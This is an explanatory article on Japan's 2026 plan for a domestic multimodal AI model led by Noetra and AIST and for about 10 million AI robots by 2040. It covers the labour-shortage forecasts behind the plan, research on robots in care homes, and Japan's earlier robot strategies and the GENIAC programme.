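# Japan's 2026 plan for a domestic AI model and 10 million AI robots by 2040

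## What Japan announced on 30 June 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Japan's AI robot plan is a group of policies that the Japanese government drew up in 2026. They aim to put about 10 million AI-controlled robots to work in the country by 2040 and to produce a Japanese AI model that robot makers can build on. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) leads the effort. Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, and ministers hope robots will do jobs that employers can no longer fill. They also want Japanese firms to be able to compete in a field where American and Chinese companies are investing heavily. The plan became widely known through two decisions that METI announced on 30 June 2026.

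### The announcement and its echo abroad

On 30 June 2026, Ryosei Akazawa, Japan's industry minister, said the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) would release a revised AI Robotics Strategy that day, with a target of introducing about 10 million robots by 2040 across 18 areas of work. He also said that two organisations will lead the development of a domestic AI model. They are Noetra Corp., a new company with Japanese corporate backers, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute. METI's English record, *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), includes a reporter's question about whether a model from Japan alone could compete with American and Chinese ones. Akazawa answered that AIST would work with research institutions in the United States, Canada, France and the United Kingdom, and that the finished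 model would go to developers and users in Japan, some of whom might use it in business overseas.

Much of this predated the press conference, and the main news that day was the choice of Noetra and AIST. A liaison conference of the ministries concerned had adopted the strategy on 26 March and amended it on 27 May, according to the cover of ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026). Akazawa said that the revision "upholds" the figure of 10 million, but the number of fields had grown. A ministry summary of 30 April, METI's *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026), lists 16 fields. The amended strategy has 18, adding medical care and a combined field for restaurants and food manufacturing.

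Foreign media covered the announcement in July. Agence France-Presse (AFP) combined the two decisions in one report, which CNA published online in Singapore on the afternoon of 1 July as *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the same text under the same headline. Other outlets treated the two decisions as a single plan. The full headline of TechRadar's *Japan reveals new Noetra plan to flood the country* credits Noetra with the 10 million robots. Noetra's commission is for a model, and the robots are a national target that other companies will have to make, sell and buy robots to meet.

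### A robot target, a model project and a growth strategy

AFP's report also brought in a national growth strategy, so that three sums of very different kinds now circulate together.

The government aspires to have 10 million robots by 2040, but nobody has a contract to meet that target. AFP wrote of robots "operating" by 2040, while the ministries wrote of introducing them. Introducing them is a slightly weaker promise, since a robot installed in 2030 may no longer be in use ten years later. The ministries also defined the scope more narrowly than the coverage did. AFP's examples of the technology begin with self-driving cars, while the strategy centres on "multi-purpose robots", which are self-controlled machines on legs or wheels that can do varied tasks, indoors or out. The strategy leaves self-driving cars and drones to other policies, except where they share technology, standards or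 training with robots.

Press reports usually put public funding for the model project at up to 1 trillion yen, about $6.1 billion, over five years. *日本斥資兆元啟動國產AI計畫 聚焦製造業優勢突圍美中競爭* (吳, 2026) gives the figure in yen, and AFP gives it in dollars, adding that the payments depend on results. METI's planning slides of 13 April, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ（初版）* (2026), list a budget for one year only, 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026. The project's founding document, NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, sets the five-year term but gives no total. The 1 trillion yen is best read as a ceiling that later annual budgets may not reach.

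The largest figure, 370 trillion yen (about $2.3 trillion), is the total public and private investment in a much broader 14-year growth strategy, which AFP dates to May. The strategy covers 17 sectors, including chips, quantum technology, nuclear fusion and AI for machines. Most of the investment is unrelated to robots, and the total includes money that the government hopes companies will spend. The state's 1 trillion yen for the model is equivalent to less than 0.3% of that total.

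### How a general model comes to move a robot

A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that a technician has taught it. In a warehouse, it can lift boxes precisely all day, as long as every box arrives in the same place. According to the ministries, these robots have largely stayed inside factories because they are expensive to teach and handle anything unexpected poorly.

Physical AI, which aims to remove that limit, is AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a machine, such as a robot, a vehicle or a whole factory line. In slides of 15 July, the Cabinet Office (2026) described a shift from making robots memorise actions to making them understand the world. A warehouse robot of this kind would look at a shelf it had never seen, take an instruction such as "put the small boxes on the trolley", and work out the movements itself.

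One Japanese company, Atom, is trying to build such a machine with state support. The project summary, NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発*, describes a two-legged, two-armed robot with five-fingered hands and force sensors, for picking and sorting goods and later for assembly work. Atom wants to have 200 robots and 150,000 hours of usable data by September 2029. Its goal, on the company's own test, is a success rate of 90% on tasks in conditions the robot has trained for and 75% in unfamiliar surroundings.

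The government's route from a general AI model to a working robot of this sort has several steps.

1. A developer trains a *multimodal foundation model*. "Multimodal" means that it learns from several kinds of data: text, images, video, sound and sensor readings. "Foundation" means that others make specialised models from it. METI wants this one to learn from records of heat and wear in factories, which hardly exist on the web. Training leaves the developer with the model's *weights*, the numbers that it has learned. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own computers and adapt it.

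2. The developer passes the weights on. With a closed commercial model, customers send their questions to the supplier's servers and never hold the weights. NEDO, the state agency in charge of the project, requires Noetra's side to supply them widely to Japanese developers and users.

3. Another team makes a *robot foundation model*, which turns what a robot sees and is told into movements and works across many tasks and machines. The ministries mention distillation, in which a large model's answers serve as lessons for a smaller one; a robot has little power and computing capacity on board. The team adds data from real robots, often with a person steering them by remote control, and from simulations. A simulated box never behaves quite like a real one, so the robots also need practice in mock-up workplaces.

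4. A *system integrator*, a firm that fits robots into workplaces, adapts the result to one particular warehouse. It connects the robot to the conveyors and stock system. The model must also work with the fast, simple controls that keep the robot balanced and stop it when a person steps in the way.

5. The robot goes to work and records what happens. Developers use those records to improve the model, and the better model makes the next installation cheaper.

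The government places much of its hope in the last step. It argues that Japan came late to models that learn from web text, but has decades of factory data that rivals cannot easily copy. This data will give Japan an advantage only if companies share it and someone puts it into usable form. The government acknowledges in the strategy that much of it is not yet fit for training AI.

Noetra's commission covers the first two steps. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), an industry body, is already working on the third under a separate NEDO project, and the ministries want a test version of its robot foundation model released around June 2027. A version that draws on the domestic multimodal model is to follow as soon as possible. A delay at Noetra would therefore not by itself stop the robot programme.

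### What "sovereign" means here

Akazawa said "domestic" in his remarks, while the press and the companies used "sovereign AI". NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), for example, refers to partners that develop and apply "sovereign AI in Japan". The term means AI that a country can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers, though how much independence this requires is open to dispute. AFP presents sovereign AI as a solution to over-reliance on American and Chinese technology, while Hsiao (2026), in *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*, connects it with control over infrastructure and data.

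NEDO's more specific argument for a domestic model is that if Japanese developers build on foreign models, other countries' business plans and energy situations will shape what Japanese AI can do and how much electricity it uses. Foreign export controls could also limit which models are available. Export controls were a current concern that week. On 29 June China had banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 20 more Japanese companies and organisations, and reporters asked Akazawa about the ban at the same press conference.

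A model whose weights are stored in Japan answers those concerns, since no foreign supplier can switch it off. The project is sovereign in its model and data, but it still depends on foreign chips. Noetra plans a computing centre with about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia.

### Who does what, and when a year ends

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet created the Council for Japan's Growth Strategy, which sets investment priorities. The council presented a draft investment roadmap for the 17 fields at its third meeting, on 10 March. Seisanzai Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026) reported that AI and semiconductors headed the list, with AI robots as a key product.

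The liaison conference that adopted the AI Robotics Strategy exists because the places where the robots would work, such as farms, care homes and police stations, fall under different ministries. Each ministry examined its own fields for the implementation roadmap, the annex that sets out the tasks and obstacles in each field. METI, which is responsible for robot makers and AI developers, wrote the papers and ran the expert meetings that preceded the strategy.

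The state funds the model through a grant to the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), METI's agency for research and development projects, which commissions the work. METI convenes a governing board that sets the model's goals. NEDO appoints the project manager and, every year, a committee of outside experts to judge the model at a "stage gate", a review that decides whether the project continues. According to NEDO's summary of the winning bid, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, Noetra develops and supplies the model, while AIST does the longer-range research into theory and design with institutes in Japan and abroad. The project has been called FRONTia since July.

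Japan's fiscal year runs from 1 April to 31 March and takes its name from the year in which it begins, so fiscal 2026 ends on 31 March 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* reported that a first model could appear "as early as this fiscal year", which left room for a release in March 2027. The project's final year, fiscal 2030, ends in March 2031. The strategy sets the robot target for 2040, but GENIAC's *Event Report* (2026), from the METI programme that supports AI developers, gives fiscal 2040, which would extend the deadline by three months, to March 2041.

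### The main dates of 2026

- 21 January: METI holds its first expert meeting on the strategy. MLex's *Japan begins drafting national AI robotics strategy, eyes service robot gap* (2026) notes that the ministry began with the reasons for Japan's weakness in service robots.
- 10 March: The Council for Japan's Growth Strategy discusses its draft roadmap for 17 fields.
- 24 March to 22 April: NEDO (2026) accepts bids for the model project.
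- 26 March: The liaison conference of ministries adopts the AI Robotics Strategy.
- May: The government announces the 370 trillion yen growth strategy, by AFP's dating.
- 14 May: METI and NEDO choose two further projects on robot foundation models and nine on preparing industrial data, according to METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026).
- 27 May: The ministries amend the strategy.
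- 19 June: The Cabinet Office (2026) has a draft of a new AI Basic Plan, the government's general policy on AI, in English translation.
- 30 June: Akazawa announces the revised strategy and the choice of Noetra and AIST.
- 1 July: AFP's report carries the news abroad.
- 10 July: The government releases an interim draft on AI for particular fields. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026) counts 19 of them, a separate list from the 18 robot fields and the 17 fields of the growth strategy.
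- 16 July: METI launches FRONTia in Tokyo. Takaichi sends a video message and puts the expected public and private investment in physical AI and semiconductors at 80 trillion yen by fiscal 2040.
- November: The Tokyo company Sakana AI starts work on Sawara, a Japanese foundation model of its own for industry, cybersecurity and defence, as Stenlund (2026), in *Japans drag mot USA och Kina*, reported on 30 November.

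## Japan's shrinking workforce and the case for robots

Japan's working-age population (ages 15 to 64) peaked at 87.26 million in 1995. Tanikawa put the number for 2040 at about 60 million in *労働力不足に対する、CPSを基盤としたIoT、AI、ロボットの活用*, a set of slides from AIST. The Statistics Bureau estimated it at 73.7 million in October 2024, so Japan is about halfway to that level. The first half of the decline took 29 years, and the second should take about 16. Migration can still change the 2040 number, but births can't, because everyone who will be of working age then is already alive. The national population institute's 2023 projection assumes more arrivals than its previous one, and in it the working-age population doesn't fall below 60 million until 2043.

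So far employers have made up for much of the decline by hiring more women and older people, and about 67 million people had jobs in 2022. However, the supply of these additional workers is running low. METI's *Fourth Report of the Committee on New Direction* (2025) described Japan's labour participation as the highest in the world and noted that firms felt about as short-staffed as they had in the bubble economy of around 1990.

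### Forecasts for 2040 run from a large shortage to a surplus

Forecasts of how many workers Japan will lack in 2040 depend mostly on the forecaster's assumptions about AI. In *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計*, written for the Nomura Research Institute, Matsuoka and Hayakawa (2026) forecast a shortage of about 11 million workers, with the worst gaps in essential jobs and outside the big cities. A forecaster interviewed in リクルート カレッジマネジメント (2026), a magazine for university managers, left AI agents and robots out of a 2023 estimate. The latest version includes them and shows a surplus of workers in 2040.

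In *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか*, a study for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, Hoshino (2026) ran the same model with and without AI, which shows how much the results depend on it. He scored occupations on how easily software or robots could take over their tasks, using the labour ministry's descriptions of about 500 jobs. He assumed that software could eventually replace 25% of all work and physical AI another 15%, and that by 2040 employers would have realised 60% of the software potential and half of the physical potential. The results, in millions of workers relative to 2025, are as follows.

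| Scenario | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spread of AI | −1.8 | −8.1 | −15.7 |
| Software AI only | +1.1 | +2.3 | +2.7 |
| Software and physical AI | +1.7 | +7.5 | +13.4 |

The surpluses result from the 25% and 15% figures, which Hoshino chose to fit a range of international studies. He left out new jobs that AI might create, which would shrink the surpluses, and productivity gains from other sources, which would enlarge them. The table is better evidence of how much the outcome depends on AI than of how many workers Japan will need.

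In METI's official forecast, settled on 5 March 2026, the number of people in work falls from 67.06 million in 2022 to 63.03 million in 2040 (*2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について*, 2026). AI, robots and better-trained staff do the work of about 2 million more people, and no large overall shortage appears. METI built the underlying model with RIETI, a government research institute. According to Fukao (2025), in *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計*, the model is distinctive because it estimates the effect of AI and robots for each industry and occupation.

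That result depends on strong growth. METI assumes that domestic investment grows by 4% a year, to 200 trillion yen in fiscal 2040, and that the economy grows by 1.7% a year after inflation. In the version without an active industrial policy, growth is 0.1%. The forecast describes what happens if METI's policies work, so it isn't evidence that they will.

Its more useful part is the mismatch between occupations. METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), the fuller version from June, gives these figures in millions.

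| Occupation | Workers needed in 2040 | Workers available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 10.39 | 14.76 | 4.37 too many |
| Specialists who put AI and robots to use | 7.82 | 4.43 | 3.39 too few |
| Field workers (factories, building sites, services and so on) | 32.83 | 30.23 | 2.60 too few |
| Factory production workers, included in the row above | 7.31 | 5.25 | 2.06 too few |

Almost four-fifths of the shortage of field workers is in factory production, where Japan already uses robots heavily. Farming, forestry and fishing together lack 1.1 million field workers and construction lacks 310,000, while transport and postal services have a surplus of 260,000. METI's forecast of a transport surplus already assumes that hauliers will use machines. It estimates that without generative AI and similar technology, Japan would need 2.4 million people to carry and handle goods, compared with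 2.0 million in the forecast and 1.3 million in a variant with faster progress in AI.

The largest shortage is of mechanical engineers, IT technicians and others who put AI and robots to use. Japan had 2.36 million of them in 2022 and would need more than three times as many. METI expects faster progress in AI to raise that demand further. This is a problem for a robot plan, because using robots to fill other jobs would increase the need for technicians. A farm that cannot find pickers, for example, may also be unable to find anyone to maintain a picking robot.

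METI's projections have also changed quickly. In June 2025 it expected a surplus of about 3 million workers across administrative, sales and service jobs. Nine months later, after examining automation job by job, it projected a surplus of well over 3 million for office staff alone.

### Where employers cannot find people now

Care for older people is the clearest case. The health ministry expects Japan to need 2.72 million care workers in 2040 and to be 570,000 short. In fiscal 2023, the ministry counted about 14 openings per applicant for home-visit care jobs and about three per applicant in residential homes. Robots are harder to use in home care than in residential homes, because every flat is different and there is rarely a colleague nearby to help when the machine gets stuck.

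In logistics, 52 companies went bankrupt in 2025 because they could not find enough staff. That is a record for the industry and the second-highest figure for any industry, according to the ministries' implementation roadmap. In construction, the credit research firm Teikoku Databank counted 111 such bankruptcies in fiscal 2024, out of 350 in the whole economy. Builders are losing older tradespeople and attracting few young ones, and those who remain spend part of the day carrying materials, recording measurements and clearing up. The ministries want robots to take over these tasks first so that carpenters and electricians can focus on their trades.

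However, short-staffed employers often struggle to afford robots or justify buying them. A care home cannot charge more to pay for a robot, because the state sets its fees. Many hauliers are small and handle a varying volume of goods, so robots bought for the busy season stand idle when demand falls. The roadmap acknowledges that manual work is often still cheaper in civil engineering. Most specialist building contractors are tiny firms that cannot afford a robot or hire someone to run it.

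### From shortage to exports: the government's reasoning

The AI Robotics Strategy uses the labour shortage to argue for industrial policy. Ageing countries run out of workers first, so their employers will want robots before others do. Early orders let manufacturers invest in mass production, which lowers prices and attracts more buyers. Early use also produces operating data sooner, which manufacturers use to improve the robots. They then sell these better, cheaper machines abroad. The government hopes Japanese firms will take more than 30% of a world market it expects to reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040.

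The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a labour shortage will lead to robot orders. Japan was already ageing when earlier governments adopted robot plans in 2015 and 2019, yet the ministries concede that those plans did not create enough demand for stable production. Makers would not build in volume without buyers, but prices would not fall enough to attract buyers until they did. If demand is higher this time, it will be because AI has made robots easier to install and more adaptable, or because the state buys and subsidises more of them. Japan is also not the only country whose ageing population could favour robots. The ministries themselves refer to developed countries in general, and South Korea and China are ageing quickly too.

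The link between customers at home and sales abroad has better support. Japanese companies hold about 70% of the market for industrial robots, chiefly those for making cars and semiconductors, and Japan's own factories have been demanding customers for decades. Japanese makers lost ground in service robots, where the domestic market was slow to start. Both cases fit the government's argument but do not prove it. The ministries also blame the makers' habit of building hardware and software together for each use while cheaper modular designs were spreading, a problem that a larger home market alone would not have fixed.

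The data Japan would gain from its warehouses should help robots in similar warehouses in Germany. Data from its care homes may be less useful abroad because their layout, fee rules and bathing customs are particular to Japan.

### What robots have done to jobs and care work

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) used records of Japanese industrial robot shipments from 1978 to 2017, broken down by the buyer's industry and the robot's task. Prices fell faster for some tasks than for others. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, for example, carmakers, who weld a lot, had more reason to buy robots than makers of electrical machinery, who mostly assemble. The study used these differences to separate the effect of robots from that of a general boom, in which firms buy machines and hire people at the same time. It found that falling robot prices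 increased both the number of robots and the number of jobs, across industries and across local labour markets.

This finding is good news for anyone who fears that robots destroy jobs, but it is more ambiguous for a government that wants to need fewer workers. The likely explanation is that robots cut costs, which raised sales, and firms hired more people to meet the demand. If AI robots have the same effect, the companies that adopt them will grow and may compete harder for scarce staff. The study also covers only fixed machines in factories, many of which could export what they made. A care home cannot export its services, and most factory robots are not suited to its work.

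Evidence from care homes is therefore more relevant to the new plan. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, compared Japanese nursing homes in prefectures with different subsidies for care robots. A home's location affects its chance of a subsidy but should not otherwise affect its staffing, so the comparison reduces the risk of mistaking the effects of good management for the effects of robots. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses' monthly wages were lower, which the economists read as a sign of a lighter workload, perhaps with fewer night shifts or less overtime.

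*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), by the same three economists, followed individual homes over time and distinguished between kinds of robot. Employment and retention again rose with adoption, most clearly for monitoring robots, which watch over residents and alert staff. Care workers shifted time towards tasks that need human contact. Homes with robots also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure sores. The government hopes for both better care and easier retention, but these findings are associations, and a home that buys monitors may be improving in other ways too.

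In the nursing home that anthropologist James Wright observed for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), however, robots created new tasks for staff, some of which replaced time with residents. Staff tried three machines: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robot seal that AIST developed to provide comfort; and Pepper, a talking humanoid that led exercise sessions. They had to wheel Hug from room to room and soon stopped using it. Residents joined Pepper's sessions only after a care worker stood beside it, repeating its instructions and copying its movements. Paro also needed supervision.

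The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to. A monitor fixed in a bedroom saves a worker a walk down the corridor at night and needs little attention, while a machine that lifts or entertains people has to be fetched, set up, watched and cleaned. The economists' strongest results are for monitors, but the AI Robotics Strategy centres on machines that move around and handle things, which are closer to those that disappointed the care workers Wright studied. Hug and Pepper predate today's AI, and a robot that understands speech and navigates by itself might need less help, but nobody has yet shown this on a large scale in ordinary care homes.

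The ministries have been somewhat cautious in choosing early tasks in care, starting with keeping records, carrying meals and tidying rooms. Lifting, bathing and toileting, which take much of a care worker's effort and strain the body most, come after about 2030. Hoshino expects care facilities to be short 610,000 workers in 2050 with or without physical AI. That result follows from his assumption that bodily contact is hard to automate, though Wright's observations give some reason to take the assumption seriously.

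### Foreign workers, higher pay, longer careers and office staff

Japan is already bringing in more workers from abroad. More than 2.3 million foreigners worked there in October 2024. In March 2024 the cabinet raised the five-year ceiling for "specified skilled workers", a visa for occupations with shortages, to 820,000. A new training and employment scheme is due to replace the much-criticised technical intern programme in April 2027. The government is pursuing immigration and robots together. METI includes foreign workers in its projected labour supply for 2040, so the shortages it projects are those that would remain after they arrive. But it does not list them separately, and its projections don't show how many more workers from abroad would be needed to close the gap or how their cost would compare with that of robots.

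Raising pay is the usual remedy when an employer cannot fill a job. Unions and employers agreed average rises of 5.1% in the spring of 2024, although total cash wages rose by only 2.8% that year. METI wants wages to keep growing by 3.3% a year, which would take average hourly pay from 2,885 yen in fiscal 2021 to 5,366 yen in fiscal 2040. It is also pressing large companies to accept higher prices from small suppliers, so that the suppliers can raise pay. In care, the government largely decides pay because it sets the fees. Higher pay would draw people into care, but mostly from other employers, many of whom are also short-staffed. It would also make robots more worthwhile, because each hour of labour they replaced would save more money. Shuto, a member of METI's committee, doubted that labour-saving technology alone would bring broad wage rises, and recalled that earlier technologies had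 split the workforce into well-paid and badly paid jobs.

Longer careers can add less to the workforce than they once did. Hoshino's scenario without AI assumed that more women and older people would work, yet it still projected a shortage of 8.1 million workers in 2040. Robots could help by enabling more people to work. Tanikawa proposed that older people, people with disabilities and parents with small children operate robots from home, so they could do physical work without the strain or the commute. He also preferred a robot that does the work of one person in a team of two to one that replaces a lone worker completely. This is a more modest aim than full autonomy, and it leaves someone on hand when the robot fails.

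Software may be the strongest alternative to robots, because it is already spreading through offices. Hoshino estimates that software alone would turn the national shortage into a surplus by 2030. But surplus clerks do not automatically become care workers or farmhands. With software alone, some occupations would have 5.2 million surplus workers in 2040 while others would have 2.9 million unfilled jobs. Adding physical AI would cut the unfilled jobs to 1.1 million. On these assumptions, robots would reduce unfilled jobs by about 1.8 million compared with software alone, a substantial contribution but much smaller than the headline shortages.

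Retraining could achieve some of the same reduction. METI is classifying about 1,300 skills so that workers can see which ones employers want and which courses teach them, and it plans to link this information to job advertisements. It has also begun holding regional meetings of employers, schools and local governments, starting in Hokkaido in February 2026. Geography will limit the effect of these measures, because METI expects Greater Tokyo to have 1.93 million more workers than jobs in 2040, most of them office staff, while Hokkaido will be 410,000 workers short and the north-east of the main island 530,000 short. To fill one of those jobs, an accountant in Tokyo would have to learn a new trade, move several hundred kilometres and quite possibly accept lower pay. METI has set no target for how many people should do so.

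## Robot strategies and AI programmes from 2015 to 2025

The 2026 plan is Japan's third national robot strategy in eleven years. Shinzo Abe's government adopted the first in 2015, which already covered farms, care homes and building sites, and four ministries drew up the second in 2019. Neither brought robots into workplaces outside factories on the scale the government wanted. From 2024 the state also paid companies to train AI models. Within two years officials had concluded that Japan was behind in language models and should look for opportunities in machines.

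### A lead built in car and electronics factories

Japanese carmakers and electronics firms began installing robots in large numbers in the 1980s. They made long runs of identical products, which suits a machine that repeats one movement, and the larger firms employed engineers who could set the robots up. By 1995 Japan was using about 387,000 industrial robots, 64% of the world total, according to Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting (2016). Suppliers grew up around this demand. The Japan Robot Association's *Summary Report on Technology Strategy* counted 153 robot manufacturers in 2000, though only a few made robots alone. Japanese firms also came to dominate the market for robot parts. The first strategy, the *New Robot Strategy* (2015) from the cabinet's Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization, put their world share at over 90% for key components such as precision gears and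 servo motors.

Other countries then automated faster than Japan. The number of robots at work in Japan stayed near 300,000 in the early 2010s, while China's rose from about 52,000 to 190,000 in four years. By 2014 Japan had about a fifth of the world's total. Japanese robot makers benefited from the demand abroad. By 2017 they were exporting almost 80% of the robots they built, and their sales in China had quadrupled in five years to 61,400 units. But the Chinese market grew faster than their sales, so their share of it fell from 65% to 44%, according to the expert panel behind the 2019 plan. Their share of units sold worldwide had dropped from around 90% in the 1990s to just under 60%.

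Robot use in Japanese manufacturing was also slipping, from 332 robots per 10,000 workers in 2012 to 308 in 2017, when South Korea had 710. Japan had once been the largest buyer of its own robots, but by then it exported most of them.

### Why service robots went to others

Service robots work outside the factory line, for example in warehouses, hospitals, shops and homes. By 2022 their market was far larger than the market for industrial robots. METI's slides for its first expert meeting in January 2026 break down both markets by the makers' home region, using a survey done for NEDO.

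| Makers' home | Share of industrial robots, 2022 | Share of service robots including drones, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 65.9% | 11.7% |
| United States | 0.5% | 35.5% |
| Europe | 16.1% | 15.2% |
| China | 15.1% | 33.3% |
| Others | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Size of market | 0.8 trillion yen | 2.8 trillion yen |

These shares imply that Japanese companies sold about 530 billion yen of industrial robots and 330 billion yen of service robots, slightly less than a quarter of the two markets combined. The service figure probably understates Japan's position in the robots the 2026 strategy covers, because it includes drones, a market that the Chinese company DJI dominates and the strategy mostly leaves out. The AI Robotics Strategy cites a later NEDO survey that puts Japan's share of the industrial robot market at about 70% for 2024. That figure is too rounded to show a recovery from 65.9%, and METI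 still described the share as declining in January 2026.

One of the two reasons the government gives for the weakness in service robots is that Japanese makers had few customers at home outside manufacturing. Industrial robots were the country's main robot business, and of the 37,703 shipped within Japan in 2015, only 155 went to buyers outside manufacturing, according to the Japan Robot Association. Those figures exclude machines built purely for service work.

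The other reason is the way Japanese companies build robots. In slides from June 2025, METI's robot policy office describes a conventional system as an arm, a camera and perhaps a moving base, each with its own software, plus a central controller programmed for one site. This design suits a car factory because the supplier has tested everything together, the system rarely fails, and the line may run for years without much change. A restaurant that wants a robot to clear tables needs a different combination of parts, so somebody has to write the connecting software again for one small order.

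Foreign developers increasingly separate a robot's software from its hardware. They use common software such as ROS, an open-source system that lets programs communicate with arms, cameras and sensors from different makers. A programmer can then write an application for picking or carrying once and reuse it on other hardware. The resulting systems are less reliable because no single company is responsible for the whole, and METI wants a body to test and certify the components.

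Officials had understood this problem for a decade. In the 2015 strategy, they called for modular robots on a common platform and warned that Japan might become a "Galapagos", Japanese shorthand for products that evolve in isolation and sell only at home. Between 2017 and 2019, a state project paid seven groups of hardware developers and five software developers to build such platforms. Noriaki Ando of AIST, who led the project, said at its closing meeting that the aim was to pool many small orders into a market worth serving. Five years later, METI's robot office was making the same case with much the same chart. It probably still had to because the established makers had little reason to change. Bundled products had won them most of the industrial market, and opening their controllers would have helped competitors first.

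### The 2015 targets and what became of them

The New Robot Strategy promised a "robot revolution" by 2020, the year Tokyo was due to host the Olympics. The Cabinet Secretariat (2015) listed these goals in its English summary:

| Area | Goal for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Robots for manufacturing | Market doubles from 600 billion to 1.2 trillion yen |
| Robots for other industries | Market grows twentyfold, from 60 billion to 1.2 trillion yen |
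| Care | Market of 50 billion yen for care robots |
| Medicine | Support to bring more than 100 robot-based devices into use |
| Infrastructure | Robots in use for 20% of important and ageing structures |
| Farming and food | Self-driving tractors in use, more than 20 new types of robot |

To reach that goal, the government wanted 100 billion yen in public and private money to go into robot projects. The state may provide ten times that amount for the 2026 domestic AI model alone.

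The manufacturing target required growth of about 15% a year over five years, and the target for other industries required 82% a year. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2015) noted that the latter meant creating, within five years, a service robot market twice the size of the existing industrial robot market, which could not be achieved by continuing past growth.

In manufacturing, growth fell well short of the doubling the government had wanted. The Japan Robot Association's figure for total shipments in 2014, 590 billion yen, is close to the strategy's starting point, so the same series is a fair, though unofficial, measure of progress. The association's later tables put shipments at 804 billion yen in 2019 and 781 billion in 2020, about a third higher than in 2014. Shipments were already a third below the target in 2019, so the pandemic does not explain the gap. Orders even rose by 5.8%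 in 2020 to 859 billion yen, which the Japan Robot Association's *2020年度 事業報告書* (2021) attributes largely to Chinese demand late in the year.

The strategy aimed to make Japan the world's best user of robots, but exports accounted for nearly four-fifths of the increase in robot shipments since 2014.

Japan missed its service robot goal by far more, although the evidence is rougher. METI's market shares imply that Japanese makers' worldwide sales of service robots in 2022 were little more than a quarter of the government's 1.2 trillion yen target for 2020. The two figures use different definitions, and the sales estimate includes drones and exports, but no plausible adjustment closes the gap. Naoko Mori, a researcher at the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry, wrote in February 2020 that reports of new robots and trials had multiplied since about 2018, but that one could hardly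 say the promised revolution was happening.

The government created some of the institutions it had promised. It set up the Robot Revolution Initiative, a forum for companies, universities and officials, and built a robot test field in Fukushima. It had also promised a "Robot Olympics", which became the World Robot Summit. A preliminary event in Tokyo in 2018 drew about 80,000 visitors and 126 teams from 23 countries and regions.

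### The 2019 plan and the missing integrators

The second strategy was a cross-industry plan of about 15 slides, with no target for sales or for the number of robots in use. It focused on system integrators. Most Japanese integrators had built their businesses serving large car and electronics companies, and the country needed many more that could work for a bakery or a small parts supplier.

The panel found a commercial obstacle as well as a shortage of people. When an integrator automates a difficult task for one food company, other food companies would buy the same solution, but by business custom the integrator can't easily sell a client's tailor-made system to that client's competitors. It therefore starts each job almost from nothing. The panel proposed model contracts that would allow reuse, and suggested requiring groups that receive subsidies to publish part of what they developed.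 It also wanted technical colleges to train integrators, and wanted "mega-integrators" to take on large projects abroad.

In 2019 the ministries also began trying to make buildings "robot-friendly" by changing layouts and routines so that simpler robots could work in them. For instance, a delivery robot that can call a lift by radio does not need a hand to press the button.

Between the first strategy and 2023, the state ran more than 30 robot development projects. NEDO concluded in its Robot Action Plan of April 2023 that the robots and their components had improved but still did not meet the needs of workplaces. It proposed starting with a particular job and designing the robot, the premises and the working routine together.

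The ministries reached a similar judgement in the AI Robotics Strategy of 2026. They credited the earlier plans with bringing companies, universities and officials together and with making the workplace itself a subject of policy, but were more critical of progress on adoption. They found that integrators had not become capable enough in jobs that are hard to automate, that common parts and standards were lacking, and that demand had stayed too low for steady production. As a result, trials seldom led to volume production and were followed by more trials.

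An earlier version of the strategy, which METI published in October 2025, also said that those in charge had not sufficiently foreseen how fast AI would advance or how feasible multi-purpose robots would become. The adopted strategy leaves this admission out of its review of past plans. It was useful because the failure to foresee AI was the only problem listed that earlier plans had not identified. The 2015 strategy had already noted the shortage of integrators, and the 2019 plan was mainly about it, so the government knew about that problem but has struggled to fix it.

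### GENIAC and the attempt to catch up in AI

In February 2024, more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, METI and NEDO started the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) to build up Japan's own ability to train large models. The programme began as part of an existing fund for communications technology. Training takes thousands of hours on expensive processors, which few Japanese developers could afford. Under the rates METI listed in January 2026, GENIAC covers half of a large company's computing costs and two-thirds of those of a small firm or startup.

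The programme also helps developers to obtain data, such as call-centre recordings, medical images and video from shops and building sites. It runs events where they share what they have learned, and many participants agreed to publish model weights, code or accounts of what went wrong, which was meant to spread skills. NEDO's *ポスト5G情報通信システムの開発*, a catalogue of the projects, describes how the University of Tokyo brought together about 100 developers in eight teams. Each team was to build a model with 10 billion parameters, or weights, and the best would go on to build one with 50 billion.

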